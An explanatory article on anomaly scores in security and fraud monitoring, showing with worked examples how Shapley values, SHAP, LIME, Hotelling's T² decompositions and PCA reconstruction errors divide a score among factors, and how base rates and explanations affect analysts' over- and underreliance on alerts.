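# Factor-level explanations of anomaly scores and their effect on analysts' scepticism and trust

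## Anomaly scores, alerts and the two ways a reviewer can go wrong

An anomaly score measures how far a case departs from what a model has learned to treat as normal. Security teams score logins this way, and banks score payments. Nobody can read every event, so software ranks them and sends the highest-scoring ones to a person as alerts. Many systems also show how much each factor, such as the country or the hour, added to the score. Each amount is a factor contribution, and the full set for one score is a breakdown. Designers offer breakdowns partly so that reviewers will catch the system's errors, but a list of reasons may also make people accept an alert more readily, whether or not it is right.

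### From a login to an alert

Microsoft's *Tutorial* for Sentinel, its software for collecting and analysing security logs, teaches analysts how to investigate with the example of an employee who signs in through a virtual private network (VPN) they have never used before. A VPN routes traffic through a server elsewhere. The log records the sign-in as one row, with an account, a time, a network address and a browser. The software can identify the row as unusual only by comparing it with other rows, called the reference population. According to Microsoft's list of anomalies, Sentinel compares an account with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. The result can depend on the comparison, because a country that is new for one employee may be ordinary for the sales team.

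*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) gives one formula for turning such comparisons into a number. For each feature of the login, the software divides the share of all logins on the service that have the same value by the share of this user's past logins that have it. It multiplies these ratios together, then multiplies the result by the ratio of the user's expected share of attacks to the user's share of logins. When the service has no attack data, this last ratio equals 1 for a user of average activity.

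Suppose that 5% of all logins come from the VPN's country. This user has never logged in from there, but the software gives unseen values a small share instead of zero, say 0.5%, so the ratio is 5 / 0.5 = 10. The browser is used in 20% of all logins and 80% of this user's, which gives a ratio of 20 / 80 = 0.25. The score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the familiar browser reduces the score by three quarters.

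The service then automatically asks for further proof of identity if the score exceeds a threshold. Wiefling and colleagues point out that a threshold set too low makes the service challenge every login, while one set too high lets every attack pass as legitimate. They tested the formula on 31.3 million login attempts at a service of the telecoms company Telenor. With well-chosen thresholds, it rarely challenged genuine users, even when it blocked more than 99% of attacks that used the right password and imitated part of the victim's usual context. In a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, a high score goes to an analyst instead of triggering an automatic request for proof.

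The analyst has to find out why the login was unusual. Microsoft's tutorial describes a common false alarm in which one user signs in from New York and London within an hour. The analyst learns from the user that a VPN was on, and checks whether the user is known to connect from those locations and whether colleagues do too.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

A supervised risk score estimates how likely a case is to be bad, using a model trained on past cases with known outcomes. An anomaly detector does not require known outcomes. It learns what is common and scores how unusual each case is, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of an attack. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an employee who copies and prints far more than usual for an innocent reason. The detector has correctly found a statistical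 outlier, but the employee is not a threat.

Vendors do not always distinguish unusual activity from suspicious activity. Microsoft's list of Sentinel anomalies first calls activity outside the baseline "anomalous and therefore suspicious", but later warns that anomalies "don't necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behavior". The name of a score does not reliably show what it measures either. *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (2023) defines a login "risk score" as deviation from expected values, so it is an anomaly score in the terms used here. Microsoft presents sign-in risk in Entra ID Protection, its product for guarding accounts, as the probability that a request does not come from the account's owner. Yet one of the detections it uses, "unfamiliar sign-in properties", compares the address, location, device and browser with the user's history.

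A large contribution from "new country" to a supervised risk score means that the model associates new countries with bad outcomes in past cases, whereas the same contribution to an anomaly score means only that the country is rare for this user. Most studies of human reviewers have used explanations of supervised risk scores, so it is somewhat uncertain whether their results apply to anomaly detectors.

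Many scores of either kind combine several inputs or several detectors. Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation*, from documentation that the software company no longer updates, describes a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how improbable the current value is, the values in the eleven preceding time intervals, and the length and size of the anomaly. Elastic also lowers old scores when a bigger anomaly occurs, because values near 100 represent the biggest anomalies to date. An event that scored 90 last month may therefore score 60 today, although nothing about the event has changed.

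### What the reviewer sees

On a Sentinel screen, Microsoft shows an "Anomalous Logon" with a score of 0.8 beside the name of the account. The record behind it holds a list of reasons in the form of true-or-false flags, for instance that the user connected from this country for the first time, or that the browser is uncommon in the organisation. Flags name factors without sizes. A full breakdown adds the sizes, which designers often compute as Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's added effect over all orders of adding the factors. For the VPN login, an invented breakdown might look like this:

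| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting level for any login | 0.10 |
| First login from this country | +0.35 |
| Internet provider rare in the organisation | +0.20 |
| Unusual hour | +0.20 |
| Familiar device | −0.05 |
| **Anomaly score** | **0.80** |

The VPN explains both the country flag and the provider flag, because its server is abroad and uses a foreign provider. A reviewer who counts rows will treat them as two pieces of evidence instead of one. Microsoft tells analysts that a single flag may be benign and that risk emerges when several align. That is good advice only when the flags vary independently, which these two do not.

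A breakdown is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's score depended on, and a list of oddities can be plausible without being faithful. In the same guidance, Microsoft notes that Sentinel's anomalies come from machine-learning models and "don't map one-to-one to individual features", and it directs analysts to the reasons recorded for each alert.

### Most alerts are false

Suppose a system scores 10,000 events and 10 of them are truly bad. That share, 0.1%, is the base rate. The detector catches 90% of the bad events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 bad events, and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. The reviewer receives about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real:

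9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

A detector with respectable error rates has produced a queue in which eleven out of every twelve alerts are false. No one reviews the 9,891 events that did not raise an alert, and one of them is an attack.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security with less favourable numbers. In the paper's example, a small installation writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if a detector never misses an intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms are real when it raises false alarms on one in 100,000 records. When it does so on one in 1,000, only around 2% are real. Axelsson expected such a low share to "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm. The arithmetic is sound, but the prediction about the officer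 was untested.

Field data show a similar imbalance. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from one American research computing centre between 2018 and 2022. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. The alerts came from rules that staff had written, so the study's figures describe reviewers' workload in general and are limited evidence about anomaly detectors in particular. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. Another 49% were known as benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. The VPN login is similar. The detector correctly identified it as unusual, and the analyst who closes the alert supplies a fact that the model never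 had.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The consequences of each error depend on what the output was.

| | The case is bad | The case is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Dismissing it is underreliance: the reviewer throws away a real threat | Confirming it is overreliance: the reviewer endorses a false alarm |
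| **Low score** | Leaving it alone is overreliance: a real threat gets through | Pursuing it is underreliance: the reviewer wastes an investigation |

Blind trust in an alert leads to a blocked account or an accusation against someone who did nothing, while blind trust in a low score leads to a missed attack. The missed attack is hard to notice because in most monitoring systems nobody looks at low-scoring cases. At Yang and colleagues' centre, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks of those years.

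Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes it as relying on automated systems "without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs". Automation bias is a habit of mind, whereas overreliance is an outcome. A reviewer can investigate an alert carefully and still wrongly confirm it, and a reviewer who confirms every alert without reading it will be right whenever the system is.

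*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and argues that measuring trust does not show whether reliance is appropriate. An analyst can distrust a tool and still have to use it. Reliance is also hard to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. If the person and the system agree from the start, no one can tell whether the person relied on the system. Overreliance is therefore hard to study in ordinary work, where an analyst who opens an alert has usually seen the system's verdict before forming a view.

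### Selective scepticism and blanket distrust

Selective scepticism means doubting the false alarms, while blanket distrust means doubting every alert. The earlier queue of 109 alerts contained 100 false alarms and nine real threats. A reviewer with blanket distrust dismisses nine in ten alerts regardless of their content, leaving about 10 false alarms and about one real threat. About 8% of the remaining alerts are real, the same share as before, because indiscriminate doubt removes real and false alerts in proportion. A selective sceptic also dismisses 90 of the false alarms but only one of the real threats, so eight of the 18 remaining alerts, or 44%, are real.

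Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates the two abilities at work here. Let H be the share of correct alerts that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong alerts that the reviewer accepts, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(F);
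- the general willingness to accept, whatever the quality of the output, shows in c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a positive c means a lean towards rejection.

With blanket distrust, the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are both 10%, so sensitivity (d′) is 0 and the response criterion (c) is about 1.3. For the selective sceptic, H is 89% and F is 10%, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is close to 0.

Accuracy alone would miss this. A reviewer who dismisses all 109 alerts unread is right about 100 of them (92%), while the selective sceptic is right about 98 (90%), so the worse reviewer scores higher. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that studies of accuracy and of agreement with the system fail to reveal whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand.

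*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and finds that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. But a general shift towards accepting or dismissing alerts only reduces one error by increasing the other, so dismissing more alerts across the board is a bad choice where a missed intrusion does far more harm than a wasted check. Overload makes both errors more likely. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, list blanket rules that suppress alerts and excessive reliance on the tool's severity scores among the ways analysts cope.

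### Two hopes and a fear

One hope is that breakdowns expose bad reasoning behind a score. The analyst sees that most of the 0.80 comes from the country and the provider, remembers that the company introduced a new VPN on Monday, and closes the alert. With only the score, the same analyst would have had no obvious way to challenge it.

The other hope is that explanations direct the analyst's attention. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a case may have thousands of features, and that an analyst who receives a true anomaly may fail to recognise what is wrong with it. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and the analyst recognises 80% of those, the organisation stops 72%. A short list of the features that mattered most should help the analyst recognise more of the attacks the detector catches. But Siddiqui and colleagues caution that if the detector flagged a real threat for irrelevant reasons,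 the telling features may come late in the list. They also caution that the list may not help the analyst clear normal cases any faster, which is a serious limit in a queue where 100 of 109 alerts are false alarms.

A factor breakdown may make a wrong alert persuasive, because it explains why the score is high, and a wrong alert also has a high score with real oddities behind it. For example, "First login from this country" is true of an employee using a new VPN, but the breakdown doesn't list this innocent explanation because the model has no input for it. The breakdown would be identical if a thief in that country had used the employee's password at the same hour, through the same provider and with a copy of the usual device details.

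## How a score is divided among its factors

In the breakdown of the VPN login's score, the country contributed +0.35 and the internet provider +0.20. How software calculates these contributions depends on how it built the score. If the score is a sum, the contributions are its terms. Most scores are not sums, so the designers have to choose a rule for dividing an amount that several factors produced together.

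### Scores that are sums

Suppose that a detector compares an employee's day with the same employee's past days on three features, a feature being a single input to the model. It measures how far each one lies from its average in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The login time is 1 standard deviation from average, the amount of uploaded data 3, and the number of servers contacted 2. The anomaly score adds up the squares:

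1² + 3² + 2² = 1 + 9 + 4 = 14

The contributions are 1, 9 and 4, and they are exact. Squaring gives disproportionately more weight to large deviations, so the uploads contribute more than twice as much as the servers although they deviate only one and a half times as much.

Comparing each contribution with its size on an ordinary day helps show which ones are unusual. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, a squared deviation exceeds 6.6 on only 1% of days, so only the uploads stand out here. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) applies this idea to industrial monitoring by giving each contribution its own control limit, a high percentile of the values it takes while the process runs normally.

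Some scores are products, such as the login score in the previous section, which was 10 (country) × 0.25 (browser) = 2.5. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, 2.30 − 1.39 ≈ 0.92. The breakdown is again exact, but its terms add up to the logarithm of the score rather than the 2.5 on the reviewer's screen.

### Two ordinary values in an odd combination

A sum of squares treats the features as unrelated. For example, the hours an employee is logged in and the number of files the employee opens might have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always move together. If the number of files is 2 standard deviations above average one day while the hours are 1 below, neither value is extreme, and the sum of squares is only 5.

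The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised features z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, its square is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²) = (4 + 3.6 + 1) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 45.3

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, give the 97.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution as a common cut-off for outliers, which is 7.4 for two features. The sum of squares falls below it, and the Mahalanobis score is six times as high.

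The score is so large because the hours nearly determine the files. When the hours are 1 below average, the files are typically 0.9 below average, with a remaining standard deviation of only √0.19 ≈ 0.44. The actual value of 2 is 2.9 above the typical value, or 6.7 of these smaller standard deviations.

The score of 45.3 is the sum of a term for the files (4 ÷ 0.19 = 21.1), a term for the hours (1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.3) and a cross term of 18.9 that contains both. Dividing the score between the two features is harder than calculating it because the formula does not assign the cross term to either one.

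### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. In a breakdown the features are the players. Let v(S) be the score that a set S of features produces by itself, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the weights in square brackets turn it into the average over all orders in which the features can be added.

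The rule requires a value for each subset of features. Suppose that value is the subset's squared distance, calculated as if the other feature did not exist. Then the value is 4 for the files alone, 1 for the hours alone, and 45.3 for the two together.

| Order of entry | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Files, then hours | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| Hours, then files | 44.3 | 1.0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **24.1** | **21.1** |

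The two shares add up to 45.3, apart from rounding. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all three conditions listed by Mayrhofer and Filzmoser. The shares must add up to the total, two features that always make the same difference must get the same share, and a feature that makes a larger difference in one game than in another must not get a smaller share in the first game.

This is a reasonable notion of fairness, but it does not make the result a good explanation. Separately, the two features add a total of 5 to the score, so 40.3 of the 45.3 comes only from their combination. Shapley's rule gives half of that to each. Neither value was extreme, but a reviewer who sees one bar of 24 and another of 21 would naturally think that both were. The employee opened many files in little time, and no bar represents that mismatch.

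Correlation also determines whether a Shapley value is worth the extra calculation. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, studied how well a Shapley value identifies a sensor that an attacker has tampered with. They assumed an ideal classifier that has the true likelihood of any readings with and without an attack. They proved that when the sensors are independent, a test based on the Shapley value makes exactly the same decisions as a test of that sensor's reading alone. When two sensors are strongly correlated and the attack is a constant shift, the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the single-reading test if the correlation is positive and more if it is negative.

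### What it means to leave a feature out

Most models need a value for every feature, so the software must fill in a value for any absent feature. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, describe two common ways to do this. One inserts a fixed reference value, such as the average. The other averages the score over the values that the absent feature might take, given the features that are present. For anomaly scores, they propose searching near the case for the values of the absent features that make the score as low as possible, so that whatever score remains must be due to the features that are present.

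Each solution divides the same 45.3 differently. The base is the score when every feature is absent.

| Treatment of the absent feature | Base | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to its average | 0 | 30.5 | 14.7 |
| Average over its usual values, ignoring the correlation | 2 | 29.5 | 13.7 |
| Average over its usual values, given the other feature | 2 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| Choose the value that gives the lowest score | 0 | 24.1 | 21.1 |

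For this score, an unrestricted search for the lowest value gives the same answer as each subset's own squared distance. The treatments that ignore the correlation give the files about twice as much as the hours, while the others give the two nearly equal shares. All four breakdowns apply Shapley's formula correctly, so a vendor who advertises "Shapley values" has not specified what the bars mean.

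Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the average because it makes the calculation fast. If ωⱼₖ is the entry for features j and k in the inverse of the covariance matrix, the share of feature k is:

φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)ωⱼₖ

There is no need to average over orders, and the work no longer doubles with each added feature. They also describe setting a feature to its average as equivalent to dropping it from the calculation, which is true only for uncorrelated features. Here the files alone are worth 21.1 when the hours are set to their average, but 4 when the hours are dropped.

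The choice can even change the sign of a contribution. Suppose the hours had been 1 above average instead of 1 below, so the many files came with a long day. The squared distance falls to 7.4. With absent features set to their average, the files get 11.6 and the hours get −4.2, so the long day looks reassuring because it makes the many files less surprising. If each subset of features is scored by its own squared distance, the files get 5.2 and the hours get 2.2, which makes the long day look slightly suspicious. Adding a feature can never reduce that kind of distance, so no contribution can be negative.

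Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate a value for each pair of features, 2(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)ωⱼₖ. On the original day, the value for files and hours is 18.9. A screen that showed pairs as well as single features would at least point the reviewer to the mismatch, though 30 features would produce 435 pairs.

### Hotelling's T² and the order of the factors

Factory engineers faced this problem decades before anyone explained machine-learning models. They monitor a process with Hotelling's T², which is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the averages and correlations estimated from normal operation. When T² exceeds a limit, they know that something has changed but not which measurement to check. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, trace the use of T² in quality control to Hotelling's work on bombsights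 in 1947.

Mason, Tracy and Young offered an answer in *Decomposition of T² for Multivariate Control Chart Interpretation* (1995). They split T² into one term per variable:

T² = T²₁ + T²₂.₁ + T²₃.₁,₂ + …

T²₁ measures how unusual variable 1 is by itself, T²₂.₁ measures how unusual variable 2 is given variable 1, and so on. Each conditional term equals the T² of the variables included so far minus the T² without the latest one. For the files and hours, the possible splits are 4 + 41.3 and 1 + 44.3, the same as the two orders in the Shapley table. Averaging Mason and colleagues' decompositions over all orders gives the Shapley values, provided that each subset's value is its own squared distance.

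The division of a score can look very different depending on the order in which the factors are taken. Lee (2018), in *Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic*, works through a water sample with five measurements and a T² of 26.1. Lee prints two of the 120 possible orders, and the last column below shows the terms averaged over all 120.

| Measurement | pH first, then phosphate, nitrate, oxygen, residue | Oxygen first, then phosphate, pH, residue, nitrate | Average over all orders |
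|---|---|---|---|
| pH | 1.0 | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| Phosphate | 9.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Nitrate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dissolved oxygen | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Residue after evaporation | 9.9 | 11.2 | 4.2 |

Phosphate appears to be a major cause in one order and irrelevant in the other. Averaging removes this arbitrariness, but it also hides the individual terms, which can help identify a broken relationship. Lee demonstrates a shortcut that Mason and colleagues published in 1997. It first tests each measurement separately, and here none comes near the limit of 7.9. It then tests each measurement given one other. Phosphate given pH scores 9.3 and pH given phosphate 8.9, both above the limit of 8.2. The other three measurements look normal together, so the procedure stops after 25 calculations instead of the full 80. The result indicates that the relationship between pH and phosphate has changed. The two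 rise together in normal samples, but in this one pH was low and phosphate was high.

This is easy to miss in the averaged column, where pH and phosphate are only the two longest of four substantial bars. Even so, commercial software tends to report variables one at a time. Minitab's *Using decomposed T2 values to investigate your process*, for example, describes a function in the statistics package that calculates each variable's contribution to an out-of-control point.

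### Reconstruction errors

Many detectors compress a case and rebuild it. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with the directions in which normal cases vary most. Cases that follow the usual pattern survive the compression, while others come back distorted. The anomaly score is the total squared distortion:

e(x) = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature i. As the score is a sum over features, it comes with a ready-made breakdown.

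The main direction for files and hours is the one in which both rise or fall together. If PCA keeps only this direction, then for the day with files at 2 and hours at −1, it rebuilds both values as 0.5. Each feature is off by 1.5, so each contributes 2.25 to a score of 4.5. The bars are equal, and again they do not represent the mismatch between files and hours.

The Mahalanobis score of 45.3 can also be split by direction instead of by feature, which gives 0.3 for the shared rise and fall and 45.0 for the difference between files and hours. Bersimis and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Kourti and MacGregor, which finds the directions with high scores and then plots how much each variable contributes to them. They warn that a direction does not always have a physical meaning. With two features, a direction is easy to name, as with "the difference" here, but a weighted mixture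 of 40 features may have no name that an analyst would recognise.

Software packages can divide the same detector's score differently. Eigenvector's *T-Squared Q residuals and Contributions*, part of the documentation for a data-analysis package, defines contributions to T² so that their squares add up to the total. With both directions kept, the squared contributions are 26.1 for the files and 19.2 for the hours, which is another way to divide the 45.3.

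A more serious difficulty is that one feature's error can spread to others. If three temperature sensors normally agree and one suddenly reads 3 degrees too high, PCA reconstructs all three at 1 degree above normal. The squared errors are 4 for the faulty sensor and 1 for each of the others, so the two working sensors account for a third of the anomaly score. With less symmetrical data, a normal feature can have the largest error.

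Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, divides the total error among the features by Shapley's rule instead of using each feature's raw error. The value of a subset of features is the expected error when only those features are known and the others follow the correlations that PCA has learned. There are too many possible orders in which to add the features, so Takeishi averages over a random sample of them. In a test on car specifications with one feature altered, this method ranked that feature first in 48% of trials, compared with 32% for the raw errors. Some of the shares can be negative, which Takeishi considers hard to interpret because the error itself is always positive.

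An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds cases more flexibly than PCA. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) first pick out the features that the network rebuilds with the largest errors. They then use a Shapley-based method to find which other features led to each error.

Antwarg and colleagues give the example of a prescription for a large quantity of painkillers to a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses who was recently in a car accident. Suppose the network rebuilds the quantity as 20 tablets when the prescription is for 90. A feature that pushed the rebuilt value down, perhaps the absence of other illnesses, contributes to the anomaly, while one that pushed it up towards 90, perhaps the accident, offsets it. The paper shows contributing features in red and offsetting features in blue, in a table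 with one row for each badly rebuilt feature. The table places the quantity next to the facts that make it surprising, which a single row of bars cannot do, but it does not divide the total score.

### SHAP and the cost of calculating it

Shapley values became popular in machine learning mainly through SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP writes a model's output for one case as:

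output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), φ₀ is the average output when one knows nothing about the case. In the VPN breakdown, it is the "starting level for any login" of 0.10. The remaining terms are Shapley values.

Researchers developed SHAP for supervised models, but the formula accepts any function that returns a number, so it can also divide an anomaly score. Each factor's contribution depends on the reference population that supplies the average. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for every dollar of a payment. If the average payment is $100, the amount of a $500 payment contributes 4. Compared with business customers who pay $450 on average, it contributes 0.5. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tried different reference populations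 for models of card fraud, including only genuine payments and only frauds. The explanations changed noticeably for several of the supervised models. For an isolation forest, an unsupervised detector that scores a case by how few random splits separate it from the rest, the leading features stayed mostly the same but their order changed.

The other problem is computing time, because a model with 30 features has more than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, so no one knows a fast method for every model. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear equation to the results. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Takeishi and Kawahara used the sample size that the SHAP software recommends, 2n + 2,048, or 2,108 subsets for 30 features. Kernel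 SHAP also assumes that the features are independent, so for files and hours it would produce the 29.5 and 13.7 in the earlier table.

Sampling can still be slow. On Psychoula and colleagues' server, SHAP took 39 seconds to explain the isolation forest's score for one case using 600 reference cases, and 319 seconds using 4,000. At those speeds, explaining the earlier queue of 109 alerts would take 71 minutes with the smaller reference set and almost ten hours with the larger one.

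TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models that consist of decision trees, a common choice for fraud scores. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no splits to a final leaf. Instead of running the model once per subset, TreeSHAP goes through each tree and tracks what share of all subsets would reach each leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the time as proportional to the number of trees, times the maximum number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. With 100 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps. An earlier version, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), points out that older methods credited each feature with the change in output along the tree's own path. This amounts to using a single order of the features, which is as arbitrary as using one decomposition of T².

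### LIME, a local approximation

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), replaces the model with a simpler one near the case being explained. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), the software creates variations of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear equation with few features to the outputs. Features with large coefficients count as important. Because the variations are random, the explanation is itself somewhat uncertain.

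A coefficient measures how fast the score would change if a feature moved slightly, which is different from the feature's share of the score. For the score of 14 at the start of this section, the contributions were 1, 9 and 4, but the slopes at the observed values are 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 12 instead of 14. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* likewise names exact adding-up as the property that distinguishes SHAP from the original LIME.

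Slopes have an advantage in the case of the files and hours. The score would rise by about 30.5 per standard deviation of extra files and fall by about 29.5 per standard deviation of extra hours. Because these slopes are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, a reviewer who knows how to read them could tell that the gap between the two features matters. The reviewer couldn't tell this from 24.1 and 21.1, or from 30.5 and 14.7.

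### Several detectors in one score

Monitoring systems often combine detectors, for instance one for logins, one for file access and one for network traffic. Suppose these detectors return scores of 2, 5 and 9 on a common scale. The method used to combine the scores determines how easily the overall score can be divided among the detectors.

| Rule | Score | Logins | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
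| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 5.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Maximum, Shapley value | 9.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Weighted sums and averages of detector scores are easy to divide among features because the Shapley value is linear, one of the properties that Takeishi mentions. If each detector already has a breakdown by feature, the system can multiply each breakdown by its detector's weight and add the results to get the breakdown of the combined score. The detectors have to share a scale, or one that runs from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1.

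When the combined score is instead the maximum of the three detector scores, the 9 comes entirely from the network detector, and the other two scores could fall to zero without changing it. Shapley's rule still gives those two a share, because in some orders they enter before the network detector and raise the maximum. If a reviewer wants to know what set off the alert, all 9 points should go to the network detector. The other scores matter to a reviewer who wants to know what else looked odd, but showing 2, 5 and 9 directly would be clearer.

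When a system takes the maximum of its detectors' scores, adding up their breakdowns by feature no longer explains the overall score. Suppose one detector gives 6 because of a new country and another gives 5 because of a large download, so the overall score is 6. The higher-scoring detector's breakdown assigns 6 to the country and nothing to the download, while Shapley's rule applied to the maximum assigns them 3.5 and 2.5. A system that displays only the higher-scoring detector's breakdown leaves out a download that would have produced almost the same score by itself.

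### One feature at a time

All these methods present a finished list. Siddiqui and colleagues instead propose sequential feature explanations, which order the features without giving the size of each one's contribution. The analyst first sees the value of the most informative feature, then of the next, and stops when there is enough evidence to decide. A good order lets the analyst recognise a real anomaly after seeing only a few features.

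Two methods order the features using the detector's density, which is low for unusual combinations of values. The marginal method starts with the feature whose value is least likely by itself, then keeps adding whichever feature makes the revealed combination least likely. The dropout method starts with all the features and looks for the one whose removal makes the rest of the case look most normal. Each method also has a faster version that scores every feature once and sorts the results.

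Suppose the employee with many files and few hours also printed 2.5 standard deviations more than usual, and printing is unrelated to the other two features. The marginal method shows the printing first because it is the most extreme single value, then the files, then the hours, so the analyst cannot see the mismatch between files and hours until the last step. Dropout shows the files first, because removing them ends the mismatch. The printing is then the most unusual value left, so it comes second and the hours again come last. The version of dropout that needs less computation tests each removal with all the other features still in place. It shows the hours second, because removing them also ends the mismatch, and the analyst can see the problem after two features.

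Dropout, which needs less computation, does best on this example, but Siddiqui and colleagues recommend the marginal method. In their tests, the marginal versions generally did no worse than dropout and sometimes did much better. They suggest that removing a single feature often changes the density too little to give a clear first choice. They measured effort as the number of features revealed, and used classifiers trained on the true answers in place of human analysts.

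### Sequences of events

The methods so far assume a table with fixed columns, but security logs are sequences of events. For example, a program might start, open a file and then contact a server, and each event may be harmless except in that order. A detector for such data can have thousands of inputs. A chart with a bar for each input would be unreadable, and the small contributions of related events would be scattered across it.

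One solution is to treat a group of inputs as a single player when calculating Shapley values. If files and hours form one group, it receives the whole 45.3, and the mismatch has its own bar. In the VPN breakdown, the country and provider could share one bar of about 0.55 labelled "network connection", so the reviewer would not count the VPN twice. However, someone has to choose the groups, and a poor choice can hide a revealing detail inside a large bar.

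*CyberShapley* (2025) groups events by their connections. It explains alerts from an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads events in order, on two security datasets. The method represents each suspicious sequence as a graph, splits it into connected pieces and highlights the pieces that matter most to the alert. An analyst can then start with a chain of related activity instead of a list of low-level inputs.

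## Computational tests of whether the right factors are named

A method for dividing an anomaly score among factors always returns a complete list of contributions, even when the factors it identifies are wrong. Researchers can test the list without human reviewers, usually by altering one feature of a normal case, scoring the altered case with the detector, and checking whether that feature ranks first in the breakdown.

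A breakdown can put the wrong factor first either because it misreports the model or because it faithfully reports a bad score. For example, a detector might give an employee's day a high score only because the employee has a rare job title. A faithful breakdown shows a long bar for the job title, which gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the alert. An unfaithful breakdown might instead show a long bar for late-night downloads, which would make the same bad alert look sound. It could also make an alert about a real theft look mistaken by attributing the score to the job title.

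### A broken gauge and two healthy meters

Engineers who monitor factories call one kind of misreporting "smearing". A fault in one variable spreads through the model's reconstruction errors, so healthy variables receive contributions too. In the earlier example of three temperature sensors, the two working sensors together received a third of the score, but working sensors can receive nearly all of it.

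A hypothetical tank has one meter on the inflow, another on the outflow, and a gauge that shows how fast the level is rising. Normal readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, satisfy gauge = 2 × (inflow − outflow). A PCA detector that has learned this equation reconstructs any set of readings as the nearest set that satisfies it. The gauge then breaks and reads 9 while both meters read 0.

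| | Reading | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Outflow meter | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Level gauge (broken) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| **Anomaly score** | | | **9** |

The broken gauge has the shortest bar. PCA cannot identify which reading is wrong, so it changes all three. It changes the meters most because a small change in a meter reduces the mismatch more than the same change in the gauge.

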